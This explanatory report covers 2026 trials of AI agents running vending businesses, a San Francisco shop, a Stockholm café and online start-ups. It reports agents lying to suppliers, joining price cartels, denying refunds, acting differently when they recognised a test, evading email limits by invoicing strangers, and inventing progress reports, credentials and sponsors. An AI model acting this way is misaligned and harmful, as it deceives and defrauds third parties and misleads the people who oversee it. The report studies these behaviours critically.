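|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept unpaid goods |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Lied to suppliers, ignored refunds, joined cartels |
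| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Lied to suppliers, denied refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Proposed a price floor, broke two truces, paid refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected cartels |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Lied to suppliers and a customer, led a cartel |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices, never accepted collusion |
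| Claude Fable 5 | Below Opus 4.7 | Lied to a supplier, started cartels |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Well below Opus 4.7 | Joined some cartels, no lies found |

The Claude Opus models, taken alone, suggest a trade-off between earnings and good behavior. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 set records while deceiving people, while Opus 4.8 was more honest and earned much less. Opus 5 deceived people again and set another record. Opus 5.5 formed no cartels and earned less than Opus 5.

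Yet honesty doesn't explain most of Opus 4.8's mistakes, which an honest shopkeeper would have no reason to make. It sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 in one attempt for a worthless "membership". It often left its machine mostly empty, and in Arena it kept the price of Coke well above its competitors' even after sales had stopped. It also rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per attempt.

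It is less clear whether honesty explains Opus 4.8's weaker bargaining. Opus 4.7 got suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, possibly in part by inventing quotes. But Opus 4.8 earned considerably more when Andon Labs lowered its reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much text a model writes to itself before acting. At the highest setting, it used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, so its context window filled up more often and the software condensed the record more than twice as many times. Andon Labs suspects that Opus 4.8 lost useful information as a result. The higher earnings at the lower setting suggest that this memory loss, which is unrelated to honesty, was part of the problem.

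Fable 5 is a counterexample. It lied and colluded more than Opus 4.8 but finished behind Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in Arena, and in the solo test it earned less than Opus 4.7 at every level of reasoning effort.

The OpenAI models are the best evidence that an agent can earn well without lying. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in Arena in April. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) took its account of GPT-5.5's clean tactics from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had an interest in the comparison. But Andon Labs later confirmed that the prices GPT-5.5 cited to suppliers were real. GPT-6 Astra then earned more than any model before it without lying.

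Some of OpenAI's models did misbehave, though. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the July price agreement and cheated on it almost immediately. GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers and still won three of its four Arena attempts. It averaged $10,530 there, against $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. All three models deceived suppliers, so something other than dishonesty must explain why GPT-6 Sol won.

Kimi K3's results are weak evidence either way. It broke only one truce and earned less than half as much as its two opponents in July, but it probably earned less because it was worse at running a business, not because it behaved better. It also finished below the rule-based program in AutoVend, a simulation with no competitors to deceive it.

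Comparing different models can't show how much money an agent loses by being honest, because the models differ in too many other ways. A fairer test would be to run one model many times with the usual instructions and many times with an added rule against false statements and price agreements, then compare the balances. In the Manager Coercion Benchmark, research on AI managers cited by TechRepublic, a clear instruction not to coerce workers reduced the worst behaviour. If a similar rule made GPT-6 Sol honest and it still earned about $14,000, that would suggest its lies to suppliers had added little to its earnings.

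### Cheating, or playing the game?

Some people doubt that any of this is misconduct, because the instructions tell the agent to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance and say it will be judged on nothing else. The pressure can be greater in Arena. *Andon Labs*, a set of notes on the company's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, quotes instructions that threaten agents with shutdown if they earn less than their competitors.

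Nobody loses real money, either, and the models often identify the setting as a simulation. In one attempt, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment to customers because they were part of the simulation. On this view, bluffing a simulated supplier is like bluffing in poker, and we don't expect people who are good at poker to lie to their friends.

Petersson replies that people can usually tell a game from real life, but that nobody has shown that current models can. A model running a real shop will receive its instructions, customers' messages and stock figures as text, just as it would in a simulation. If it wrongly concludes that the shop is another test, it may cheat a real supplier because it assumes the supplier doesn't exist.

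Some of the agents' reasoning also fits badly with the idea that they were only playing. Early in one attempt, Fable 5 wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same attempt, it considered a price agreement with a rival, which it thought could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". It would not have needed an excuse if it had believed the rules allowed price-fixing. The model also refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to, so it did not think everything in the simulation was allowed.

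Andon Labs tentatively suggests that the model avoided some acts because they would be easy to detect, and accepted subtler ones. But training could also have taught it to refuse anything called fraud while leaving it less sure about hard bargaining, and these few cases don't distinguish between the two explanations.

The instruction to do whatever it takes is a weaker excuse for the agents' behaviour than it first appears. A shop owner might say the same to a human manager, who would understand it to mean whatever the law allows. Owners will give careless instructions to AI agents too. The simulation tests whether an agent supplies the missing limits itself, and several models did not.

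Still, we can't use how often agents cheat in Vending-Bench to predict how often they would cheat in a real shop. Inc. Russia reports that the researchers regard their findings as individual observations and not a sufficient basis for ranking models by trustworthiness. By contrast, when Anthropic released Opus 5 in July, it reported that in its own tests the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among the company's recent models. TechFeed points out that the two results need not conflict, since Arena combines a strong profit motive, competitors and a management that never intervenes, conditions that a standard audit may not include.

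Models can also behave better when they know they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the researcher peralice gave models a programming task designed to allow cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent after peralice added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same sentence, Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took only a couple of days and covered one task, but the size of Fable 5.2's drop suggests that good conduct in an obvious test may not carry over to real work.

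Anthropic asks its models to behave the same way whether or not they think they are being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites the company's finding that awareness of a test influenced a substantive choice in 43 per cent of audit conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32 per cent with Opus 5. cheema criticises Anthropic for not estimating whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse.

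Recognising that it was being tested seems to have made Fable 5.2 a worse shopkeeper in Vending-Bench 2. The model recalled the outline of the test's sales formula from the published paper. It suspected a trap when a supplier went out of business, and it treated customers' complaints as part of the test. It was partly right, since Andon Labs had designed both problems for the test. But it placed only small orders, which did not qualify for wholesale discounts, and paid about 40 per cent more than necessary for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks this caution explains only part of its low score, because the model also bargained weakly and kept poor track of what it had done.

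## What happened when agents were given a whole shop or café?

In April 2026, Andon Labs gave two agents premises on city streets, a budget and the ability to hire staff. Luna, which runs on Claude models, got a boutique in San Francisco, and Mona, which initially ran on Google's Gemini, got a café in Stockholm. Both handled much of the setup well, but by the autumn neither had made a profit and both had too few customers. The office vending shops had never lacked customers, because the people they served worked nearby.

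### Who ran Andon Market?

Andon Market opened on 1 April in Cow Hollow, an upscale shopping district. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. The company told Luna to run the shop at a profit and gave it a $100,000 budget, a company credit card and internet access. Luna chose to sell books, candles, prints, games and branded merchandise. It found painters on Yelp, briefed them by phone, paid them and left a review, according to bzh.life, a Ukrainian site that summarised Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026).

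Petersson said that Luna had "full autonomy" apart from the lease, in an interview that Moneywise quotes. People did rather more than that.

| Matter | What Luna did | What Andon Labs did |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Designed the brand, hired painters and a muralist | Signed the lease, obtained the permits |
| Stock | Chose products, suppliers and prices | Approved significant purchases |
| Services | Arranged waste collection and a security system | Provided Luna's tools |
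| Staff | Advertised, interviewed, chose people, set shifts | Employed them formally and guaranteed their pay |
| Oversight | Asked "the Board" for help when it got stuck | Ran software that checks Luna's conduct against its system prompt, and could step in |

Andon Market's blog post *On Running a Real Business*, written in Luna's name, lists decisions the agent made without a person's prior approval: orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, deals to sell local artists' work, and changes to shifts. This is compatible with Moneywise's account if the orders were small. Luna seems to have had real control over routine decisions and much less over expensive ones.

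The post also claims that if the store failed, the failure would be Luna's. But Andon Labs signed the lease and would owe the rent, which comes to $270,000 over three years, nearly three times Luna's budget.

### Candles and missing price tags

A New York Times reporter who visited the store in mid-April found empty front windows and no sign outside. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a reprint of the reporter's article, describes stock without price tags, including two boxes of an imitation Connect Four, four copies of a book about mushrooms, and candles in many shapes, sizes and scents. A few days later, SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) reported that Luna was still buying candles.

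Claw Times reports that Luna also got the staffing wrong the day after the grand opening and had to email employees to ask whether anyone could come in. According to bzh.life, it had scheduled too few people for the busy weekend and changed the rota after talking to the team. A human manager in the shop would have noticed the missing price tags and crowded candle shelf at once, but Luna relied on still images from a security camera. It repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk, Felix Carson, to pick it up.

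Some of the inconvenience came from how Andon Labs displayed its experiment. In September, a reporter from the local news site SFGate tried to buy a can of Olipop, a soda, but Carson, the paid clerk, wasn't allowed to sell it to him. The reporter had to pick up a telephone and order from Luna, which replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops. Slashdot quotes his conclusion that buying from a person would have been easier.

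### Luna as a boss

Luna held about 20 job interviews by video call, with its camera off, each lasting five to 15 minutes. It turned down computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience. When one applicant remarked that she couldn't see its face, Luna answered, "I'm an AI. I have no face!", but it didn't always tell applicants that it was an AI.

An applicant should know this before the interview, since it affects whether they want the job. Luna also watched its employees. After a camera image showed one using a phone during a slow hour, Luna wrote stricter phone rules into the staff handbook. Petersson told NBC News that this felt "dystopian", according to Claw Times.

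SFist reported that Luna paid female employees less per hour. Luna negotiated pay itself, so the difference could reflect bias or how each person bargained, and two or three employees are too few to tell which. Accounts differ on the number of staff. Fortune counted two full-time workers, while Pirate Wires interviewed a part-time worker who was one of three employees for *The First Human Fired by AI* (2026).

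That employee called the work the easiest job he had ever had and his manager "a damn near non-entity". Carson told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that Luna was a "decent manager" who was flexible about time off, but also that he was almost running the store himself while an AI kept a checklist. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* gives a more negative account, in which staff found it "nauseating" to report to an algorithm. Staff may have disliked the idea of an AI boss and still found this one easy to work for. Carson told TIME he hoped AI managers would not become common.

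### Who dismissed the late worker?

On 14 August, Andon Labs announced that, as far as it knew, an AI boss had fired a human employee for the first time. TIME covered the story that day in Perrigo's *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (2026). The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The dismissal seems to have happened in July.

Luna had no workplace rules until Andon Labs asked about them, and then it wrote a full handbook. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* says that under the attendance policy, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a written warning, and further lateness to shorter hours or dismissal. TechFeed reports that Luna finished the handbook six days before it hired the worker in question, then lost track of the document.

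After that, Luna treated each late arrival as a separate event. It formally recorded six and let the other 11 pass. One Sunday, the worker was alone on the shift and opened the shop 68 minutes late. On another day, the worker wrote that they would arrive at 10:45. Luna replied that this was no problem because the hour before 11 was always quiet, and the worker clocked in at 11:08.

Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna found it and proposed a documented verbal warning rather than dismissal, because it had no earlier formal step on file, but offered to go further if staff found this too lenient. A member of staff then told Luna that there had already been several offline conversations about lateness, and asked it to consider "if this is really the right fit". Luna then recommended dismissal. Petersson admitted to TIME that the request was "a leading question",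 according to The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US*.

People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, so the company authorised the dismissal, which it had also come close to requesting. Luna advised only that somebody should break the news in a conversation, and it left that conversation to a person.

A few reports describe Luna more favorably. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, writes that Luna had issued progressive warnings and arranged extra training for months. That is hard to reconcile with Luna's own message that no formal step was on file. Stan also identifies the model as Claude Sonnet 4.6, whereas Andon Labs says Luna ran on Claude Opus 4.8 at the time.

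Applying the policy may also have been unfair, because it counted only unexcused lateness and Luna had excused the worker in writing. The worker therefore had some reason to think arriving late was acceptable. But there were also complaints that the worker had charged snacks to the company card and left the shop unattended.

The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that when Andon Labs replayed the case with seven leading models, the most advanced ones reached the same verdict, while weaker ones were more hesitant. If the replay included the leading question, this mainly shows that capable models respond to hints. A more informative test would give each model only the shift records, day by day, and note when it first acted.

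Luna could be firm about immediate events. When the same worker wrote that they were heading out during a solo shift, Luna replied "STOP, please do not leave" and told them to turn round. It had already recommended the dismissal by then, but it had also made its rule about phones in direct response to a camera image. Dealing with lateness, by contrast, required Luna to remember a rule and add up incidents over several weeks.

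Luna did no better in July, when it was running on a newer model, Claude Fable 5. An employee warned that they would be half an hour late, went silent and opened the shop 91 minutes late, but Luna logged this as "no issue".

Luna was too forgiving with its real employees, but Petersson fears that future agents will be too harsh. He told TIME that developers are training models to pursue goals more ruthlessly, and that people may not want to live in a world where such models can fire them. Some of the agents in Andon Labs' simulations treated suppliers and rivals ruthlessly.

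### How much would the shop have to sell?

A month's rent of $7,500 is $250 a day. If the shop keeps half of each sale after paying for the goods, it must sell $500 worth a day to cover the rent. In general,

daily sales needed = daily fixed costs ÷ gross margin

Wages raise the figure a great deal. Andon Market's website lists 56 opening hours a week. At the $25 an hour that the invented snack shop paid, one clerk for all those hours costs $1,400 a week, or $200 a day.

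| Costs to cover | Cost per day | Sales needed per day at a 50% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | $250 | $500 |
| Rent and one clerk | $450 | $900 |
| Rent and two clerks | $650 | $1,300 |

Luna estimated that the shop would break even at about $500 a day, bzh.life reports, but that would cover only the rent. To cover one clerk as well on $500 of sales, the shop would need a margin of 90 per cent, which no ordinary retailer gets on books and board games. At $20 a customer, sales of $900 a day would require 45 paying customers, or between five and six an hour. When IEEE Spectrum spoke to Carson about an hour into a shift, two people had come in, and they had left with free pins and stickers without buying anything.

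KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported in April that Luna forecast a profit within three months and that the founders thought this unlikely. They were right. The shop had lost about $13,000 by late April, and its balance had fallen to $61,186 by mid-August. In September the SFGate reporter saw a figure of about $60,000 on a monitor in the shop. He was the only customer when he arrived on a sunny weekday afternoon. He described the stock as a jumble of joke Christmas presents and wrote that revenue was far below the cost of Luna's tokens, which would mean the shop loses money even before rent and wages.

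The balance probably understates the loss. It fell by only about $1,200 between the August and September reports, although rent is $7,500 a month and a clerk would cost around $6,000. To pay both and lose so little, the shop would have needed sales of more than $800 a day, which does not fit what visitors saw. More likely, Andon Labs pays some of the rent and wages from another account. If it paid all of them, the shop's true loss by mid-August was nearer $100,000 than $39,000. Some of the money bought things the shop still has, such as stock and a painted interior.

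Petersson blamed the losses partly on Luna's management, but its leniency over lateness cannot have cost much. Suppose the shop sold $500 in an eight-hour day, and each of the 17 late arrivals kept it shut for 68 minutes, the longest solo delay in that worker's record. The lost gross profit would be about $600, less than 2 per cent of the fall in the balance. The larger problem was that the goods Luna had chosen attracted too few buyers to cover the rent on Union Street.

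### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs wanted to see how an agent would cope with "European bureaucracy", as lukaspetersson puts it in *Andon Labs deploys AI agent to autonomously run a café in Stockholm*. The company signed a lease in the Vasastan district and handed the space to an agent called Mona, which opened the café on 18 April. Mona found a coffee supplier, set the menu and prices, and applied for food permits, according to Business Today's *Meet Mona, the AI running a real cafe in Stockholm* (2026). It also arranged electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. Fortune reports that Mona advertised for a barista, screened the applicants, interviewed them by telephone and made the offers.

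Mona did best at paperwork. Permits and supplier accounts involve forms, emails and written rules, which suit a language model. Once those are in place, someone has to estimate demand, such as how many sandwiches will sell on a given day.

On some days Mona ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits for a café with a handful of staff.

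Mona also bought 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. When the baristas said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so Mona ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). The baristas displayed the oddest purchases to customers on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame.

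Hanna Petersson, who works on Andon Labs' technical staff, blamed the context window. Once an old order drops out of it, Mona forgets placing it. That would explain the repeated purchases and might explain Luna's candles too. It can't explain the eggs, because ordering 120 eggs even once was a mistake for a café without a stove.

Mona was also an inconsistent employer. It messaged staff at all hours of the night and ignored requests for leave, according to B1 TV's *În Stockholm a apărut prima cafenea administrată de AI*, a Romanian report based on reporting by the news agency AFP. It once told a barista to expect an event for 150 people that did not exist. Yet Kajetan Grzelczak, the barista who started the shelf, told reporters that Mona was a surprisingly good boss. In Dagens PS's *Stockholms-fiket som drivs av AI-Mona*, he says he could speak his mind and add his own items to the menu,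 and that the job was nicer than his jobs at other cafés.

Emrah Karakaya, an industrial economist at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology, asked who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning, according to InternetUA, a Ukrainian technology site. Andon Labs would be the obvious answer, since it holds the lease and employs the staff. Karakaya also worried that a business without ordinary human procedures might not catch such a mistake before it hurt somebody. The baristas caught the mistake with the eggs, but that kind of check works only if a person can overrule the agent.

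By May, the café had made more than $5,700 in sales since opening, or at least $230 a day, and PYMNTS covered it under the headline *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). But Mona had started with over $21,000 and had less than $5,000 left. If the sales revenue went into the same account, Mona had spent nearly $22,000, almost four times what it had earned.

PBS's *The barista is human*, an Associated Press report, attributes much of the spending to one-time set-up costs. This is a better explanation than Landymore's, which was needless supplies, because gloves and canned tomatoes are cheap. A new café usually spends more than it earns in its first month, so neither the May figures nor Mona's sales showed whether it was succeeding.

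The later figures are much worse. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reported on 12 November that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. Ten purchases would have to average about $23 each to match the daily takings in spring.

On many of those days, Tuutti adds, Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café took, leaving nothing for milk, rent or a barista. This cost probably doesn't fall much when trade is slow, because Mona still has to read emails, plan shifts and check the stock. A busy café could spread the cost over more sales, but in a quiet one the AI manager may be among the largest expenses.

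### Research or publicity?

Andon Labs describes both businesses as safety experiments. Petersson told NBC News that the company wanted to learn how to build more ethical systems and to be open about the models' shortcomings. Hanna Petersson said it wanted to find the ethical problems of AI employers before such employers became common. On this view, the losses are a research expense. The company has also published unflattering findings about its agents, including the forgotten handbook and the 91-minute delay.

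In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market the start-up behind it, Andon Labs, and concedes that his writing about the firing helps with that. The shop's website does advertise its coverage in The New York Times, USA Today and NBC News. Andon Labs began offering its Pion platform to outsiders a month after news of the firing. In its profile at Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, the company promises "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop" and calls the safety that human oversight provides "a mirage".

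These motives can coexist. A company that tests AI agents benefits from publicity about its tests, even when the agent loses money, and the logs are informative whatever the reason for publishing them. The commercial interest matters more for how the company words its claims. "An AI boss fired a human" made headlines around the world, but in the logs, the AI manager recommended a warning until a person suggested something stronger.

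The SFGate reporter's complaint that the experiment wasn't set up to give proper results is harder to answer. There is no similar shop with a human manager and the same $100,000, and Andon Labs changed Luna's model along the way. The project can uncover problems that a simulation would miss, such as an agent forgetting its own attendance policy, but it can't measure how much worse Luna is than a person.

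Profit is a fair test of Luna and Mona, even if the shop is called an experiment and the company can afford to do without the money. Andon Labs told both agents to run a profitable business, and Petersson said in April that he thought Luna could eventually do so with better models.

Luna's blog post conceded that some customers came out of curiosity about the AI, and predicted that this wouldn't sustain a three-year lease. The café's figures support this prediction. Dozens of curious people visited every day in spring, but by November customers made fewer than ten purchases on most days. Cold weather and an unappealing menu may explain some of the decline, but it is impossible to say how much without a neighbouring café's takings for comparison.

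## Can an agent start a business from nothing and find customers?

Luna and Mona at least had premises that people walked past, which an online business lacks. In 2026 trials, agents quickly built websites and payment pages but had great trouble getting anyone to visit. Seven agents in an August trial sold nothing in 72 hours. In a test that began on 30 November, 15 agent-run companies made 12 sales to strangers in 77 hours but spent over four times what they took in.

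### Seven agents with $300 each

In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), the research group Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven leading models a Mac mini computer, web search and browsing tools, an email address, a Stripe payment account and a bank account containing $300. Their instruction was "Make as much money as you can, starting now." The group reported that the agents earned nothing in 72 hours, apart from $5 that xAI's Grok 4.5 paid itself.

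Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 built CodeProbe, a service that audits code on GitHub. It audited strangers' projects, emailed the owners free reports and offered a paid version. When it reached its email account's sending limit, it bought a subscription to another email service and sent 113 more messages before that service blocked it too. Qwen then got around the limits by creating invoices in Stripe, which emails each one to the customer. It sent 50, for between $49 and $599, to people who hadn't ordered anything. In its reasoning, it considered whether this was too aggressive and concluded that it was "a legitimate sales action".

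Grok offered to rewrite CVs, on the assumption that job seekers would pay immediately. It took 373 email addresses from a thread on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, where people had posted that they were looking for work. Bottleneck Labs also gives a total of about 780 addresses, apparently from several threads. One recipient complained publicly about getting about three emails a day. When Grok reached its email limit, it also turned to Stripe invoices and billed strangers a total of $81. Qwen had billed $12,350, so the two agents' invoices came to $12,431, all for work nobody had ordered. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents after people complained, and cancelled the invoices.

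Muse 1.2 also started a CV service. According to etailment's *KI-Agenten* (2026), a German trade-press report, spam filters blocked Muse's emails, after which it used a free trial of a bot service to order 6,000 fake page views, then did nothing for more than 50 hours. Bottleneck Labs reports that Muse's longest sleep lasted over 40 hours. Almost all the agents chose to sleep for most of the experiment.

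OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol offered to fix a company's landing page, the first page a visitor sees, within 48 hours. It sent 20 messages and got no replies. It then spent $58 on advertising, which, according to etailment, brought 48 visitors and one unpaid $19 order. Bottleneck Labs counted only 11 real visitors across all seven agents, so most of the 48 may have been bots.

The agents sent 2,797 emails in all but drew very few visitors, so the lack of revenue is weak evidence that the services were bad. According to Faisal, about 4 per cent of clicks on an advertisement lead to a purchase on a typical site run by people. At that rate, the chance that none of 11 visitors would buy anything is 0.96¹¹, or about 64 per cent. CodeProbe may even have been useful. Qwen persuaded one programmer to recommend it on social media in exchange for a free audit, and he wrote that he found it useful.

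### An app that already had users

In an earlier trial, Bottleneck Labs gave the agent an existing business. It put GPT 5.6 Sol in control of GutCheck, an iPhone app with 61 users, and told the model to grow the business as much as possible. After 24 hours, the app had 66 users and no new revenue.

Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* reports a $447 loss in its headline, but the agent's cash fell by $99.50. The other $347.50 was probably spent on inference, which the group counted as a loss in the trial with seven agents.

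| | One agent, 24 hours | Seven agents, 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Cash at the start | $350.00 | $2,100.00 |
| Cash at the end | $250.50 | $1,740.20 |
| Cash spent | $99.50 | $359.80 |
| Inference | $347.50 (implied) | $2,833.35 |
| Total loss | $447.00 | $3,193.15 |

The implied cost is about $1.08 per million input tokens, a tenth of the rate in the later trial. Providers' discounts for repeated text could explain the low rate.

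In the later trial, inference cost an average of $405 per agent. An agent that had to pay this cost from its $300 would have run out of money after about 53 hours, even if it bought nothing else.

The $99.50 is exactly the price of a campaign the agent set up with a user-testing service. The agent asked for 50 testers to raise its user count and gave them an incentive to pay for the app, so it was in effect paying people to become its customers.

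The agent had tried more ordinary methods first. It couldn't post on Reddit or Product Hunt, a site where people announce new software, and login errors kept it from advertising through Apple or Meta. It emailed Jeffrey Roberts, who founded a support group for people with irritable bowel syndrome, and asked whether it could mention the app on the group's forum. Roberts agreed, but an anti-bot check stopped the agent from posting, so it asked him to post for it, and he agreed again. This was a sensible way to reach people likely to want the app, but it depended on a stranger's goodwill.

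The agent's other decisions were worse. It sent many emails to people who had signed up to test the app. In the last 12 hours it changed the price six times, starting with a reasonable $4.99 a year and ending with a free app. Making the app free might attract users, but it ruled out revenue.

Technical faults caused some of the failure. The bank's system for issuing virtual cards was broken, which Bottleneck Labs had not noticed beforehand. The web browser also used up the computer's memory, and the agent lost three of its 24 hours to the resulting crash.

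### HurumoAI's imaginary progress

The journalist Evan Ratliff gave his agents much more time. For his podcast *Shell Game*, he founded HurumoAI, a start-up with agents in nearly every job. Marketplace's *What happens when all your coworkers are AI?* (2025) reports that the agents designed a logo, built a website and released their own AI service.

Ratliff was chief executive alongside an agent called Kyle. Other agents ran sales, technology and human resources, each with an email address, a phone number and a Slack account. Rock-Torcivia (2026) writes in *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* that Ash, the chief technology officer, once reported in detail that the app's performance on phones had improved by 40 per cent, when nobody had done any development work. Kyle invented a Stanford degree and an investment of at least a million dollars. When an agent made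 something up, the claim went into its memory and the agent later repeated it as fact.

Ratliff estimated that a tenth of what the agents told him was false. If he couldn't tell which tenth, he had to check everything, which removes much of the benefit of having staff. False claims are also harder to catch in a software start-up than in a shop. At Anthropic's office, someone could compare Claudius's records with the shelves, but a founder who can't read code has no easy way to check a claim about an app's performance.

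When Ratliff joked about holding a company retreat, the agents exchanged more than 150 messages about venues and dates in two hours and used up $30 of credit before he shut them down. The agent serving as head of sales also dismissed a human intern by voicemail, then messaged her on Slack as though she still worked there.

By May 2026 HurumoAI's app had some users, but the company had made no money. A lack of attention can't fully explain this, because HurumoAI had publicity from a podcast and national radio, as HustleGPT had from Twitter. But listeners may have been more interested in the story than in the app.

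### Twelve sales to strangers

The best evidence that agents can find customers comes from Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 for each. The rules banned cold outreach (contacting people who haven't asked to hear from you). Each business had to offer products that customers couldn't get from a chatbot and deliver them within 24 hours.

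Fable made 11 of the 12 sales and took in $697.91. Neon made the other, for $128. All the buyers came through Google advertisements, so the sales didn't depend on a founder's followers. The agents had some human help, although Faisal writes that the rules allowed none. Faisal also reports that Astra filed 21 requests for help and that Neon completed tasks the other models passed to a person.

Comparing revenue with losses gives the total cost of each sale. The table takes its names and losses from Andon Labs and its revenue figures from Faisal.

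| Business | Model | Sales | Revenue per sale | Cost per sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescheck Desk, energy-code reports for builders | Fable | 4 | $79 | $113 |
| Same Day Funeral Programs | Fable | 2 | $169 | $421 |
| Santa Picked Up and Translated by Tomorrow, combined | Fable | 5 | $9 | $65 |
| ClearLoad | Neon | 1 | $128 | $393 |

Fable's two best-earning ideas suited a business without a reputation. A builder who needs a report for a permit, or a family that needs a printed programme for a funeral, is already searching and can't wait long. Such customers have more reason to try an unknown company than a job seeker has to answer an unexpected email. The cheap products had little chance of covering their costs, because even giving one away would have cost $65 in advertising and other expenses.

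Only 1.7 per cent of clicks on Fable's advertisements led to a purchase, less than half the usual rate for sites run by people. Fable made eleven sales, which at that rate implies about 650 clicks. At a rate of 4 per cent, the same clicks would have produced about 26 sales and $1,640 in revenue, against costs of $1,711. Fable's five businesses would then have lost about $70 in total instead of $1,013, provided the extra orders cost nothing to fulfil.

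That fits Andon Labs' view that models are getting close to running a profitable business, but the accounts leave out inference costs. If Fable had cost as much to run as the average agent in the Bottleneck Labs trial, each business would have owed about $430 more, over twice the average loss per business. Andon Labs did not publish Fable's actual inference bill, which could be much higher or lower.

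Astra, which ranked first without a sale, spent only $65 per business on advertising and refused to accept websites' terms of service on a company's behalf. It also interpreted the 24-hour rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports that Andon Labs thought Astra's conclusion that doing nothing would be most profitable came more from pessimism than from data. Given the other ten businesses' results, the conclusion was correct for those three days. An owner who wants a working business would still learn more from Fable's losses, because they show which products people will buy.

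The models also differed in what they were willing to do to get things done. Neon twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms, while Fable refused to enter a false one. Neon also promised customers things it did not yet have.

### Bigger claims with weaker evidence

Other people have reported earnings by agents, some of them far larger. The larger the claim, the more the founders seem to have contributed.

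Swan AI, which sells AI software, calls itself an autonomous business. Indie Hackers' *Building an autonomous business and closing in on $1M ARR* reports that it has more than 200 customers and is approaching $1 million in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its subscriptions. All its early interest came from its three human founders' LinkedIn posts, which drew more than six million views. At one point it received 267 requests a week for demonstrations, more than the two founders who gave them could handle. Agents later took over most customer support. On its website, Swan AI claims to have added more than $300,000 of annual revenue in 30 days, but it gives no proof.

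Pancake, which also sells software for autonomous companies, claims $30,000 a month from four specialised agents, but its founders close the deals themselves. Both companies have a commercial reason to describe their businesses as autonomous, and neither shows an agent finding its own customers.

Operation Talon, a newsletter about a business run by five agents, makes a much smaller claim that is in some ways more relevant. It reports $29 in revenue after nine days without advertising or promotion. The first sale was a how-to guide. The owner had spent about $200 on an AI subscription and had 21 products on sale. The only evidence for the sale is the owner's account, and the newsletter itself is a form of publicity.

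Andon Labs also gave each of four models a radio station, $20, and the job of finding sponsors. Over about six months, Google's Gemini station sold one sponsorship for $45, according to Webmasto's *Yapay zeka ajanları şimdi de radyo yayını yapıyor*, a Turkish report. None of the stations became a sustainable business. The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months* reports that Grok announced sponsors that did not exist.

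| Case | Reported income | Evidence | Human part | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make Me a Million-Bench | $826 in 77 hours | Testers' results for each business | Some tasks | None known |
| Gemini's radio station | $45 in about six months | Press report | Andon Labs set it up | Publicity for the stations |
| Operation Talon | $29 in nine days | Owner's statement | Owner set it up | Newsletter readers |
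| Swan AI | Nearly $1 million a year | Founders' statements | Founders posted and gave demonstrations | Over six million views |
| Pancake | $30,000 a month | Company's statement | Founders close deals | Not reported |

### Why customers stayed away

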